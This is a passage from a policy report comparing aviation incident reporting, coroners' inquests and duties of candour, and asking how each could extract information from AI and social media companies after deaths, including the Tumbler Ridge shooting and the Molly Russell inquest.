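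Protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

In the warehouse case, these rules would protect the reviewer who took the threat for an outburst of anger, if that was a reasonable reading for someone with her training. They would not protect a reviewer who marked the flag as read without opening it because he wanted to go home. The hardest case is the head of investigations who read a colleague's warning and decided against calling the police. He should be protected if he applied the company's threshold in good faith, but not if he thought an attack likely and kept quiet to avoid bad publicity. Only his messages and his colleagues' memories could show his reasons, so someone has to investigate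 before deciding whether he is protected.

| | Report to NASA | EU occurrence report | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies information | Anyone, voluntarily | Listed aviation staff, who must report significant risks; others may | Crew, witnesses, airline and manufacturer |
| Who receives it | An agency with no power to punish | The employer, then the authority | An independent investigator |
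| Main protection | No name kept; no FAA fine or suspension | No punishment by the employer; limits on official use | Statements and cockpit recordings largely kept out of other proceedings |
| Where it stops | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations | Wilful misconduct and extreme disregard of an obvious risk | When an authority decides that disclosure matters more |

### Does reporting make flying safer?

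There is good evidence that reporting exposes hazards, but nobody has measured how many lives it saves. NASA credits the ASRS with a large part in the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The European Commission (2021) evaluated the EU regulation and found that the number and quality of reports had risen and the accident rate had fallen from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. It judged that the regulation had probably contributed to the fall, but said it could draw "no firm conclusions" about whether the regulation had achieved its aim of reducing accidents. That caution is right, because the accident rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation began to apply in November 2015, and airlines were adopting other safety measures over the same period.

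The evaluation found that few countries had named a body to protect people who report, although all were required to. The Commission opened proceedings against several. Only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew that their country had such a body, and only seven countries had any arrangement with their courts about the use of reports. Staff also complained that entering data left too little time to analyse it, and fewer than half of the workshop's participants had made a preventive or corrective change because of the analysis. An AI law that copied only the duty to report could also lead to a full database and overworked analysts.

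The reports are also a poor basis for statistics. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against using the number of reports to measure how common a problem is. Pilots have a stronger reason to file than baggage handlers because they have licences to protect, and a publicised hazard probably attracts more reports than an obscure one.

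### The Boeing 737 MAX

Confidential reporting and independent accident investigation had both existed for decades when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

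Boeing had known for about a year before the first crash that a related warning did not work on most of these aircraft. The message "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to alert pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors gave different readings. In 2017, Boeing's engineers found that it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. By Boeing's account, published in May 2019, its experts decided that the fault did not affect safety and could wait for a later software update. Boeing told the FAA and the airlines about the fault only after the Lion Air crash, and said that its senior leaders had not known about it before then.

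The FAA also rated the fault as low-risk, though its acting head criticised the delay. Indonesian investigators took the missing alert more seriously. The same aircraft had suffered the same trouble on its previous flight, and the crew had landed safely but left important details out of their written report. The investigators found that the alert could have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor that night. As with TWA Flight 514, the next crew did not benefit from an earlier near miss.

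Boeing had stronger warnings about MCAS itself. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee, which published this in 2020, found that Boeing had not told the FAA. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. That November, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them. Airlines first received a description of MCAS on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the Lion Air crash.

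Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, but the FAA, which was deciding when the aircraft could fly again, did not get them until October. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

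Confidential reporting did little to prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Before the Lion Air crash, airline pilots could not report problems with software they did not know existed. Afterwards, some filed reports with the ASRS. One captain complained in November 2018 that the MAX manual was badly inadequate, but the complaint was not widely known until reporters searched the database after the Ethiopian crash.

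The regulator, the FAA, also had a warning. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA expected pilots to manage the risk until Boeing changed the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying. Congress made the estimate public a year later.

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) already invited manufacturers to disclose their own apparent breaches of the rules. But a voluntary programme works only if the company recognises that it has something to disclose, and Boeing's experts had decided that the broken alert was not a safety problem. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new design, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.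 Manufacturers that withhold this information face penalties.

### What would change for an AI provider

The FAA can offer leniency to a pilot because it can suspend the pilot's licence. A content reviewer at a chatbot company has no such licence, and is more likely to fear being fired or named in a lawsuit. The European rule that bars employers from punishing people for reporting would help her far more than leniency from a regulator.

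The provider that employs her faces different risks: damages, a fall in its share price and perhaps a criminal investigation. Aviation does not protect manufacturers from these, and Boeing still had to answer lawsuits from the families. A provider that cites just culture to keep its own decisions confidential is claiming a protection that aviation mainly gives to individuals. Aviation's treatment of pilots doesn't settle whether companies should get some safe harbour of their own, which is a question about incentives.

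Removing names would also protect reporters less well at an AI company. The ASRS receives thousands of reports a month from people at many airlines and airports, so readers will rarely guess who wrote one. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. If one of them had described that discussion in a report, the others would have recognised it, even without a name.

Near misses are also harder for AI companies to identify. When two aircraft pass too close together, the danger is plain even if nobody dies. But when a user types a threat and then does nothing, the provider cannot tell whether the user came close to killing someone or never meant it. A database of such cases would raise the same privacy concerns as a duty to report every worrying conversation. Reports about failures in the product avoid both problems. A chatbot that helps a user choose a target for an attack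 has failed even if the user was joking, and an engineer can report the failure without identifying the user. An engineer can report a review queue so long that urgent flags wait three weeks in the same way.

Investigators of AI incidents would also lack a standard recorder. Aviation authorities specify what flight recorders must capture, while AI providers mostly choose what to log and when to delete it. An AI recorder would have to capture the conversation, the classifier scores and the reviewers' actions. It would also have to record the exact version of the model, because the provider may have replaced that version before investigators examine how it behaved.

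ICAO wrote its rules for accidents, but a shooting is deliberate. When aviation investigators suspect deliberate interference with an aircraft, they must inform the security authorities at once. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO decided to update Annex 13 because of doubts about whether safety investigators could finish their work independently in such cases. An AI board would face the same problem after nearly every shooting, because the police would already have the evidence and a reason to keep it confidential.

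### Proposals for AI reporting and an AI investigation board

Several proposals borrow parts of the aviation model. In October 2024 the non-profit MITRE launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents, in which organisations submit incidents confidentially and receive anonymised data about others. Airlines lacked a similar way to share warnings in 1974. However, MITRE's scheme concentrates on security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and companies choose what to submit.

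In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for outside researchers to report flaws in AI models. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form and have legal protection if they followed agreed rules. A shared centre would quickly pass each report to every provider whose model might have the same flaw. The system would reveal little about a company's internal decisions, because outside researchers never see them.

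Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The design choices they identify include the system's purpose, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. These choices affect one another. A system meant for learning can promise anonymity and destroy the original reports, as NASA does. But bereaved families who want to know who read a conversation need the originals to be kept, so one system would struggle to serve both purposes.

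On recorders, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that developers should retain activity logs and other technical information and give investigators access on request. Their proposal concerns agents, and a similar rule for a chatbot case such as Tumbler Ridge would also have to cover records of staff decisions. Keeping records longer would raise the same privacy objection as the New York order to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. A narrower rule could require full records only for accounts the provider has banned or considered referring to the police.

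In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. With powers like those in Annex 13, such a board could have read what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another in June 2025, interviewed them separately and published an account without their names. Ten months after the shooting, the families are still arguing with OpenAI about who made the decision, and they could have used the facts from that account in court.

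The United States has already tried something similar for computer security. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. Its best-known investigation examined how hackers linked to China broke into American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023. That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a digital key they used. In November it admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. In its report the following month, the board criticised the delay.

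As an independent investigator, the board had obtained a correction that Microsoft's customers could not have known to ask for. But it could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies' co-operation, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Its members also had no security of tenure, and in January 2025 the department dismissed them all while they were investigating another major intrusion, into American telephone networks.

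## What can a coroner's inquest find out from a technology company?

A coroner can order people to give evidence, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not do. The hearing is normally public, and the family of the person who died can question the witnesses. In 2022 a London coroner questioned executives from Meta, which owns Instagram, and from the image-sharing site Pinterest about the death of a 14-year-old girl. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths, but he says he cannot make OpenAI take part.

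### How an inquest works

An inquest in England and Wales has to establish who died, when, where and how. Inquests in British Columbia answer much the same questions. A technology company's conduct is usually relevant to how the person died, and the coroner decides how far to pursue that question. Suppose one of the two people stabbed in the warehouse case had died. The coroner might consider only the wound and the killer's grudge against his old employer, or might also ask what the reviewer did after reading his conversation on 5 March.

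A coroner may not assign legal blame. In England and Wales, a conclusion must not appear to decide anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. BC Coroners Service's *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest* (2026), on a 15-year-old who died of a gunshot wound, has a printed note that homicide is "a neutral term that does not imply fault or blame". A coroner can still find as fact that a product contributed to a death, and that finding can do the company a lot of damage.

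Under English law, close relatives can take part in an inquest as "interested persons", and so can anyone whose act or omission may have contributed to the death. They see the evidence the coroner discloses, and they or their lawyers may question witnesses. British Columbia lets people take part if the evidence may affect their interests. A company that takes part can therefore defend itself, but the family's lawyer can also cross-examine its staff.

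English coroners get evidence by issuing notices under Schedule 5 to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. A notice can require a written statement, documents or a person's attendance. A coroner can fine anyone who ignores a notice up to £1,000, which is too little to deter a company the size of Meta, but deliberately hiding or destroying evidence is a separate crime. Witnesses can refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them.

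The two systems differ most in how an inquest leads to recommendations. A British Columbia inquest has a jury of five to seven people, who may make recommendations, and the chief coroner passes these to the agencies concerned. Most English inquests have no jury. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a "report to prevent future deaths" to anyone with the power to reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. No one has to adopt a recommendation under either system.

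### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, from Harrow in London, died on 21 November 2017. The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, opened an inquest ten days later and finished it on 30 September 2022. Obtaining her data took up much of that time.

Early in the investigation, Walker announced that he would demand account data from several social media companies. Adams reported in *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data* that such orders were thought to be the first in a British inquest. Pinterest handed over its material in 2020, according to the chambers of the family's barristers (1COR, 2020). The family's solicitor, Varney (2022), recalls in *A family's battle against the tech giants* that the material arrived promptly and all at once. It showed when Molly had seen each image and whether she had saved it, enlarged it or only paused on it.

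Meta took about two years longer:

- In late September 2020, the night before a hearing, it sent the family's lawyers posts that Molly had liked, saved or shared on Instagram.
- By February 2021 it was refusing to discuss giving the family more.
- In February 2022 Walker ordered it to disclose how its algorithms had chosen material for Molly, along with research and posts from private accounts. Meta had argued that data protection prevented this.
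- In March 2022 it supplied the equivalent of 36,000 pages, with redactions. The hearing was due to start on 4 April, and Walker had to postpone it, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022).
- On the evening of 23 August 2022, less than a month before the new hearing, it sent more than 1,200 further posts, including some of the most distressing.

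This chronology comes from the family's law firm, Leigh Day, which had reason to be angry, but most of the dates are tied to court hearings. The March disclosure undermines Meta's privacy argument. Redaction could protect other people's privacy, which did need protecting, and Varney argued that Meta could have redacted the material all along. Meta never provided a full record of what Molly had seen on Instagram, only of what she had engaged with.

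It did provide considerable information. The Independent's *Molly Russell* reported that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100, about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She also engaged with Pinterest more than 15,000 times. According to Campaign Asia, police told the inquest that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of them with sad or depressive content.

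The two companies' witnesses judged similar material very differently. Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted that his site was "not safe" when Molly used it, and said he would not show his own children some of what she had seen. Walker asked Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, whether posts that the family thought encouraged suicide or self-harm were safe. "Yes, it is safe," she replied, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). She argued that people should be able to express their feelings, but conceded that two posts broke Instagram's rules and apologised that Molly had seen them. The court's expert, a child psychiatrist, testified that the material was not safe for Molly and had disturbed his sleep for weeks.

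Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He wrote in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That is a modest standard, and it does not mean she would have lived if she had never seen the posts. He also found that the platforms' algorithms could produce binges of such material, some of which Molly had not asked for.

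His report lists six concerns, all about how the platforms worked. They include the lack of age checks, the lack of separation between children and adults, and parents' inability to see what a child was viewing. Although the inquest was unusually thorough, its written findings included nothing about organisational signals, such as who at either company had recognised the danger before November 2017 or what they had done about it.

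Both companies met the 56-day deadline. Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) mostly describes tools it already had, such as private accounts by default for new teenage users. Meta did not agree to create separate platforms for adults and teenagers. Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) makes five commitments for the end of 2023, including limits on showing depressive content to teenagers and independent testing of its moderation. Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the responses "underwhelming and unsurprising", according to The Independent. That seems fair to Meta but harsh on Pinterest, although Pinterest's fifth commitment was only to keep working on age checks.

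Walker also asked the government to consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children online. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later. The government had proposed such a law in 2019, so the idea did not come from the inquest, but one part of the act deals directly with the trouble Walker had getting data.

### How British coroners now get platform data

Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets a coroner investigating a child's death get information from companies through Ofcom, the communications regulator. The coroner sends a Schedule 5 notice to Ofcom, which can then require companies to supply the information. Alexia Durran, the chief coroner of England and Wales, writes in her guidance for coroners, *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025), that Ofcom can ask what the child saw, how an algorithm came to show it, and whether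 the child paused on it.

A company has more reason to answer Ofcom than to answer a coroner, because Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom also understands the technology better. Durran suggests that a coroner could ask for a description of how a recommendation system works rather than its code.

Since 30 September 2025, coroners have also been able to ask Ofcom to have a dead child's data preserved. Ofcom must then issue a notice requiring a company to keep what it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can ask for extensions. Durran urges coroners to act early because some companies delete data very quickly. A notice can still fail if the child had an account the family did not know about.

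Ellen Roome campaigned to make these notices close to automatic. Her son Julian "Jools" Sweeney died in April 2022, aged 14. According to Doughty Street (2026), a barristers' chambers, TikTok refused to give a police officer his data without a court order, which the officer could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough offence. The final hearing of his inquest lasted less than half an hour. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest, partly because the first had not looked closely enough at his use of social media. TikTok told the court that it still had some of his data.

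"Jools' Law", part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, will require coroners in England and Wales to tell Ofcom within five working days about the death of any child aged 5 to 17. They need not do so if they have no duty to investigate the death or are satisfied that the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom's notice will protect the data for an initial six months. The main duty was not yet in force in July 2026.

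Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports that coroners had made 119 preservation requests by 29 May 2026, and companies had complied with all of them. Coroners had also made 13 requests for information since April 2024, and Ofcom received a response to each one. These figures may make the powers look more effective than they are. Ofcom counts a response if a company provides the information "in full or in part", so Meta's first, very incomplete disclosure in the Russell case would have counted. The requests also probably concern far fewer than 132 children, since a coroner may ask about several services for one child. For example, the first four information requests all came from a single inquest.

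The powers only partly cover chatbots. Ofcom says the act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. ChatGPT can search the web, so the act probably covers at least that function. OpenAI could argue that the act does not cover conversations in which ChatGPT did not search. Clyde & Co, a law firm, notes that the 2026 act lets ministers make new rules about illegal AI-generated content. Those rules would help coroners only if they also extended Ofcom's power to demand information to more chatbots.

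Section 101 also applies only to investigations into children's deaths. If a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge happened in England, a coroner could use section 101 to investigate the deaths of the pupils, but not the death of the attacker, who was 18. Durran's guidance allows requests about a living person's account, such as a bully's, but does not discuss the account of a killer who has died. The coroner would still have the ordinary Schedule 5 power, which covers adults and chatbots but carries the £1,000 fine.

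Coroners can also write to an AI company after a death, even if they have seen only part of the evidence. Edmund Gritt, a London coroner, sent Google a report to prevent future deaths after a child's suicide in 2025. Another coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, held an inquest in March 2026 into the death of a man who had used ChatGPT. According to pslhub (2026), a patient-safety website that summarised the Guardian's story, Wilkinson was troubled that the chatbot had expressed concern but not ended the conversation. He felt unable to act because AI was growing so fast. The law would have allowed him to send OpenAI a report, which the company would have had 56 days to answer.

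### The Tumbler Ridge inquest

Dr Jatinder Baidwan, British Columbia's chief coroner, ordered an inquest on 3 March 2026 into all nine deaths, including the attacker's. The inquest's purpose, according to BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026), is to examine the circumstances, assess "systemic and procedural issues" and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths.

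The Tumbler Ridge inquest will cover mental-health care in rural areas, how the attacker got her guns, the emergency response, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police. *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* (Mackin, 2026) reports that Baidwan told reporters the terms of reference were "as wide as you would want them to be". Two opposition politicians still wanted a full public inquiry. They asked why a hospital had released the attacker from psychiatric care and why guns had been returned to her home. With so much to cover, the jury may have only a day or two for OpenAI.

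Baidwan also said he had no power to compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part. He expected most businesses to co-operate because it was in their interests (Depner, 2026, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*).

That was a reasonable hope on 3 March, before anyone had sued OpenAI over the shooting. Sworn answers from its investigators could now help the plaintiffs, and the company is already resisting other demands for records in British Columbia. But OpenAI would look bad if it stayed away from an inquest in the province after arguing that the lawsuits belong there.

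The jury could learn a good deal without OpenAI's help. It should get the chats through their court-ordered release, and *BC Coroner's inquest to review circumstances of nine Tumbler Ridge deaths* (Brooke, 2026) reports that Baidwan expects the police investigation to be a key source. But the police may never have asked for OpenAI's internal messages, and without those or a witness from the company, the jury could not settle who decided against a referral. Baidwan could ask an American court for help under the statute that lets foreign litigants seek evidence there. It is uncertain whether a judge would find that the statute covers an inquest, which decides nobody's legal rights.

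No start date appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Baidwan promised that the inquest would skip the queue of cases and begin once his staff had finished investigating. The premier, David Eby, said the timing depended on the police investigation and any prosecutions. In May, the public safety minister said the police investigation was in its final stages (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*, 2026). In July, the local police still called it "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*, 2026).

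British Columbia has moved faster before. In April 1996, a gunman killed nine members of two families in Vernon, and the inquest took place a little over five months later. Some families have since waited far longer. Police shot Jared Lowndes on Vancouver Island in July 2021, and his inquest is due to begin on 7 December 2026, according to *Coroner's inquest scheduled into death of Jared Lowndes* (BC Gov News, 2026).

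### Could a duty of candour bind an AI company?

The Russells had to fight for information that Meta held. A duty of candour requires an organisation to tell the truth without waiting to be asked. English health care has had one since 2014, after an inquiry into terrible care at Stafford Hospital. If treatment goes wrong and seriously harms or kills a patient, the provider must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of what it knows, explain what it will look into next, apologise, and put all this in writing. An apology is not in itself an admission of liability. A provider that breaks the duty can be fined up to £2,500.

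As introduced in September 2025, the UK government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill required public authorities and officials to volunteer what they knew to inquests and public inquiries. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly failed to do so could go to prison for up to two years. Campaigners call the bill the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium crush that killed 97 people. Police had altered officers' statements about the disaster, and the families waited 27 years for an inquest to clear the fans of blame.

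The bill's duty also covered some private bodies, such as contractors doing public work, but it would generally not cover a company that sells a chatbot to the public. A legislature could in principle extend the duty to such companies, since the health-care duty already binds private hospitals and clinics.

But this duty of candour would be harder to apply to an AI provider. A hospital knows who its patient is and usually knows when treatment has gone wrong. In the warehouse case, the provider would first have to learn about the stabbings and connect the attacker's name to an account. It would then owe candour to the people he stabbed, who were never its customers, and could not be candid without revealing some of what he had typed. The English regulator can also cancel a hospital's registration, which matters much more than a £2,500 fine, but AI providers have no comparable registration.

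A duty of candour would also be harder to enforce across a national border. A British Columbia law could require OpenAI to give an inquest its internal records without being asked, but if the company refused, the province would have to enforce the law against a business whose staff and files are mostly in California.

### What families gain, and what it costs them

An inquest lets a family put its own questions to a company's witnesses in public, without having to prove a legal claim. The Russells learned that Pinterest accepted its site had been unsafe and that Meta still considered most of what Molly saw acceptable. A settlement would probably have kept both answers private. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the inquest was the first time senior executives of either company had testified under oath in a British court.

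Families can also learn things at an inquest in a cruel way. *Inquest Paused after Mother Receives Shocking News About Her Daughter* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that a 2026 inquest in British Columbia had to pause after Natasha Harrison learned from a witness's testimony that her daughter Tatyanna had been buried without her knowledge. Somebody should have told her long before the hearing.

A good result depends heavily on the family. The Russells had experienced lawyers and a determined coroner, and they were willing to wait almost five years. Babbs (2022), in *Reflections on the inquest into the death of Molly Russell*, writes that social media companies had avoided disclosure in some earlier inquests. At Jools Sweeney's half-hour hearing, the coroner did not press for the data, and the family had to investigate for itself afterwards.

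Delay will do more harm in AI cases than it did in Molly's. Instagram still existed in 2022, so Walker's concerns about it were useful. If an inquest reports on a chatbot five years after a death, the provider will almost certainly have retired the model involved, and many of the people who reviewed its flags may have left. A jury could still make useful recommendations about when to call the police or how long to keep records, because those rules can outlast a model.

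Recommendations can also be too weak to change much. In the November 2026 verdict on the 15-year-old, the first recommendation is for two ministries and a health authority to "consider reviewing" how emergency staff find crisis information, which they could do without changing anything. It would be much easier to check whether OpenAI had followed a recommendation to publish the number of cases its reviewers considered referring to the police but did not refer, though OpenAI could refuse.

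## What happened when social media companies had held warning signs?

In 2014, a committee of the British Parliament asked what information an American internet company had held before the murder of Lee Rigby, a soldier. Two men killed him near his barracks in Woolwich, London, on 22 May 2013. Five months earlier, one of them had written on the company's service that he wanted to kill a soldier. The company had also closed several of his accounts without telling the authorities. This is the closest social media precedent for Tumbler Ridge.

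### The murder of Lee Rigby

Most of what the public knows about the company's role comes from the *Report on the intelligence relating to the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby* (2014) by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies.

In December 2012 Michael Adebowale, one of the killers, exchanged messages with an extremist overseas, whom the committee calls Foxtrot. Adebowale said in graphic terms that he wanted to murder a soldier because of British military action in Iraq and Afghanistan, but he had no definite plan yet. Foxtrot encouraged him and suggested several methods, including a knife attack.

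Adebowale had eleven accounts with the company:

| Accounts | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Four | The company closed them for links to terrorism |
| One | The company closed it for another reason, then linked it to more than eight terrorism accounts |
| Two | The company closed them for reasons that seem unrelated to terrorism |
| One | Adebowale used it for the exchange with Foxtrot and closed it himself soon afterwards |
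| Three | They stayed open |

The company used software to disable the seven accounts, and no employee then reviewed their contents. The software apparently did not examine what users wrote in their messages, so it did not flag the exchange with Foxtrot. A witness from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the committee, "They left the one that said… 'Let's kill a soldier'."

The company found the exchange only when it reviewed all eleven accounts after the murder. GCHQ received the exchange on 6 June 2013, fifteen days after the attack, from a third party the committee does not name. GCHQ then sought the contents of every account through a partner agency. More than a year later it had received the contents of six, because the partner was prioritising more immediate threats.

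So the company knew about the threat only in the sense that its servers stored it. It knew slightly more about the four accounts linked to terrorism, because an automated system had classified them. OpenAI knew more in June 2025, because its employees had read and discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations.

### How the committee divided the blame

The committee found several errors by the intelligence agencies. MI5, the domestic security service, had investigated both killers. In January 2013 it failed to request phone records that would have shown a call between Adebowale's home and a Yemeni number with suspected links to extremism. Its application for more intrusive surveillance of him took nearly twice as long as it should have, and reached the Home Office the day before the murder. The committee still concluded that no single error had affected the outcome, and that the agencies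 could not have prevented the murder given what they knew.

The committee was much harsher about the company, which it called "the party which could have made a difference". It wrote that there was a "significant possibility" that MI5 would have prevented the attack if it had seen the exchange. It also warned that the company might unintentionally be providing a safe haven for terrorists.

This contrast drew criticism at once. According to a news analysis archived in News Sniffer's *Lee Rigby report*, the committee had chosen not to blame the agencies but had "no such reservations" about the company, which the press identified as Facebook. A Guardian editorial, quoted in live coverage that News Sniffer also archived, called Facebook the "new fall guy". Isabella Sankey of the civil rights group Liberty accused the committee of blaming companies "for not doing the agencies' work for them",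 in a remark that Statewatch reproduced.

The critics were right that the committee applied two standards, judging the agencies by what their officers knew and Facebook by what its servers held. The committee's best defence is that only Facebook had a statement of intent to kill. But it would have been fairer to criticise Facebook only for failing to look at four accounts that its software had linked to terrorism. Even looking at them might not have been enough, because GCHQ found "nothing to point to intent" in the other accounts it had seen. A reviewer would probably have discovered the threat only by connecting the closed accounts to the one Adebowale used to write to Foxtrot.

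The committee also had much better evidence about the agencies than about the company. The agencies gave it hundreds of classified documents, after searching as thoroughly as they would for a court case. Much of the committee's evidence about the company came from GCHQ's understanding of the company's systems, and GCHQ could not establish exactly how the monitoring worked.

Two of the committee's recommendations are hard to reconcile. Under the first, companies would review any account they close for possible links to terrorism and pass on evidence of a specific intention to attack. Under the second, they would notify the authorities whenever an automatic trigger indicates terrorism, and leave the next step to them. Company review lets the company judge what to report, as OpenAI's referral threshold does. Automatic notification would have given MI5 a reason to look harder at Adebowale, but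 it would also have sent the agencies every false alarm. In its formal response, the UK Government called the social media company's failure to detect the exchange or pass on details of the closed accounts "a very serious finding".

### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old white supremacist killed ten Black people and injured three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Four days later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, opened an investigation into the platforms he had used (JURIST's *New York AG to investigate social media platforms* (2022)). She acted on a referral from Governor Hochul, under a state law that lets the attorney general subpoena witnesses and documents in matters of public safety. According to Amsterdam News (2022), her office obtained the companies' internal material as well as their public posts and policies, and reviewed thousands of pages.

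Investigators examined platforms including 4chan, 8kun, Reddit, Discord, Twitch and YouTube, and found footage of the attack or the gunman's manifesto on at least five others, according to Good Morning America. Discord, a chat service, held the most revealing material from before the shooting. The gunman had kept a diary of his plans there for months, on a private, invitation-only server. Discord said after the attack that its records showed nobody else had read the diary until about 30 minutes before the shooting, when he invited a small group. Twitch, a livestreaming service, had little that could have served as a warning. He used it to broadcast about two minutes of the shooting itself, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022).

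James published her findings five months after the attack. She concluded that fringe platforms such as 4chan had radicalised the gunman, and she proposed delaying livestreams and narrowing platforms' legal immunity. Experts interviewed by NPR warned officials not to focus only on online spaces.

According to James's summary, the Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms* examined how the gunman became radicalised and how he used the platforms to plan and promote his attack. That makes it a useful model for obtaining records quickly from several companies at once, but a weaker one for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the dispute is about what a company's own staff recommended.

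Victims' families sued several social media companies, but a New York appeals court dismissed their claims in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs whose claims are dismissed that early usually don't reach discovery, so Section 230 can also keep them from obtaining a company's internal files.

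### What Facebook's researchers had found

Before Rigby's murder and the Buffalo shooting, the warning signs concerned particular users. Facebook also held warning signs about its products, and the public first saw many of these because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied internal documents. She left the company in 2021 with thousands of pages, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the financial regulator.

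The Journal began publishing that September. The best-known quotation from its reports came from a 2019 slide about Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The reports led to an investigation by a bipartisan group of state attorneys general and then to a federal lawsuit, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

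Facebook answered that the Journal had quoted selectively, and released two of the slide decks with its own notes. It pointed out that "one in three" referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all teenage girls. On eleven of the twelve problems surveyed, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. The company added that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers, and that asking people how an app affects them cannot establish that it caused anything.

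Those objections to the headline figure are sound, but they do less to justify keeping the research private. A finding counts as a pre-incident signal if it bears on the chance of harm, and a finding that a third of an already vulnerable group felt worse surely does. Outsiders could not judge whether the Journal's selection was fair until Facebook released the slide decks, about two weeks after the newspaper's first story about Instagram.

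### What the 2026 trials added

Lawsuits later forced the company to release far more internal material than Haugen had been able to take, including some relevant to Facebook's point about causation. Court filings by American school districts, made public in November 2025, described a 2020 company study code-named Project Mercury. According to Reuters, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company then ended the work. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, replied that the study's method was flawed and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

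Meta's worry about method was reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But having people stop using a product is a much better test of its effects than asking their opinion of it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, a larger experiment of this kind that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published the same year, found that four weeks off Facebook made adults slightly happier. Mercury's result was therefore plausible, and the effect on a typical user was probably small, but neither experiment settles how Instagram affects vulnerable 13-year-olds.

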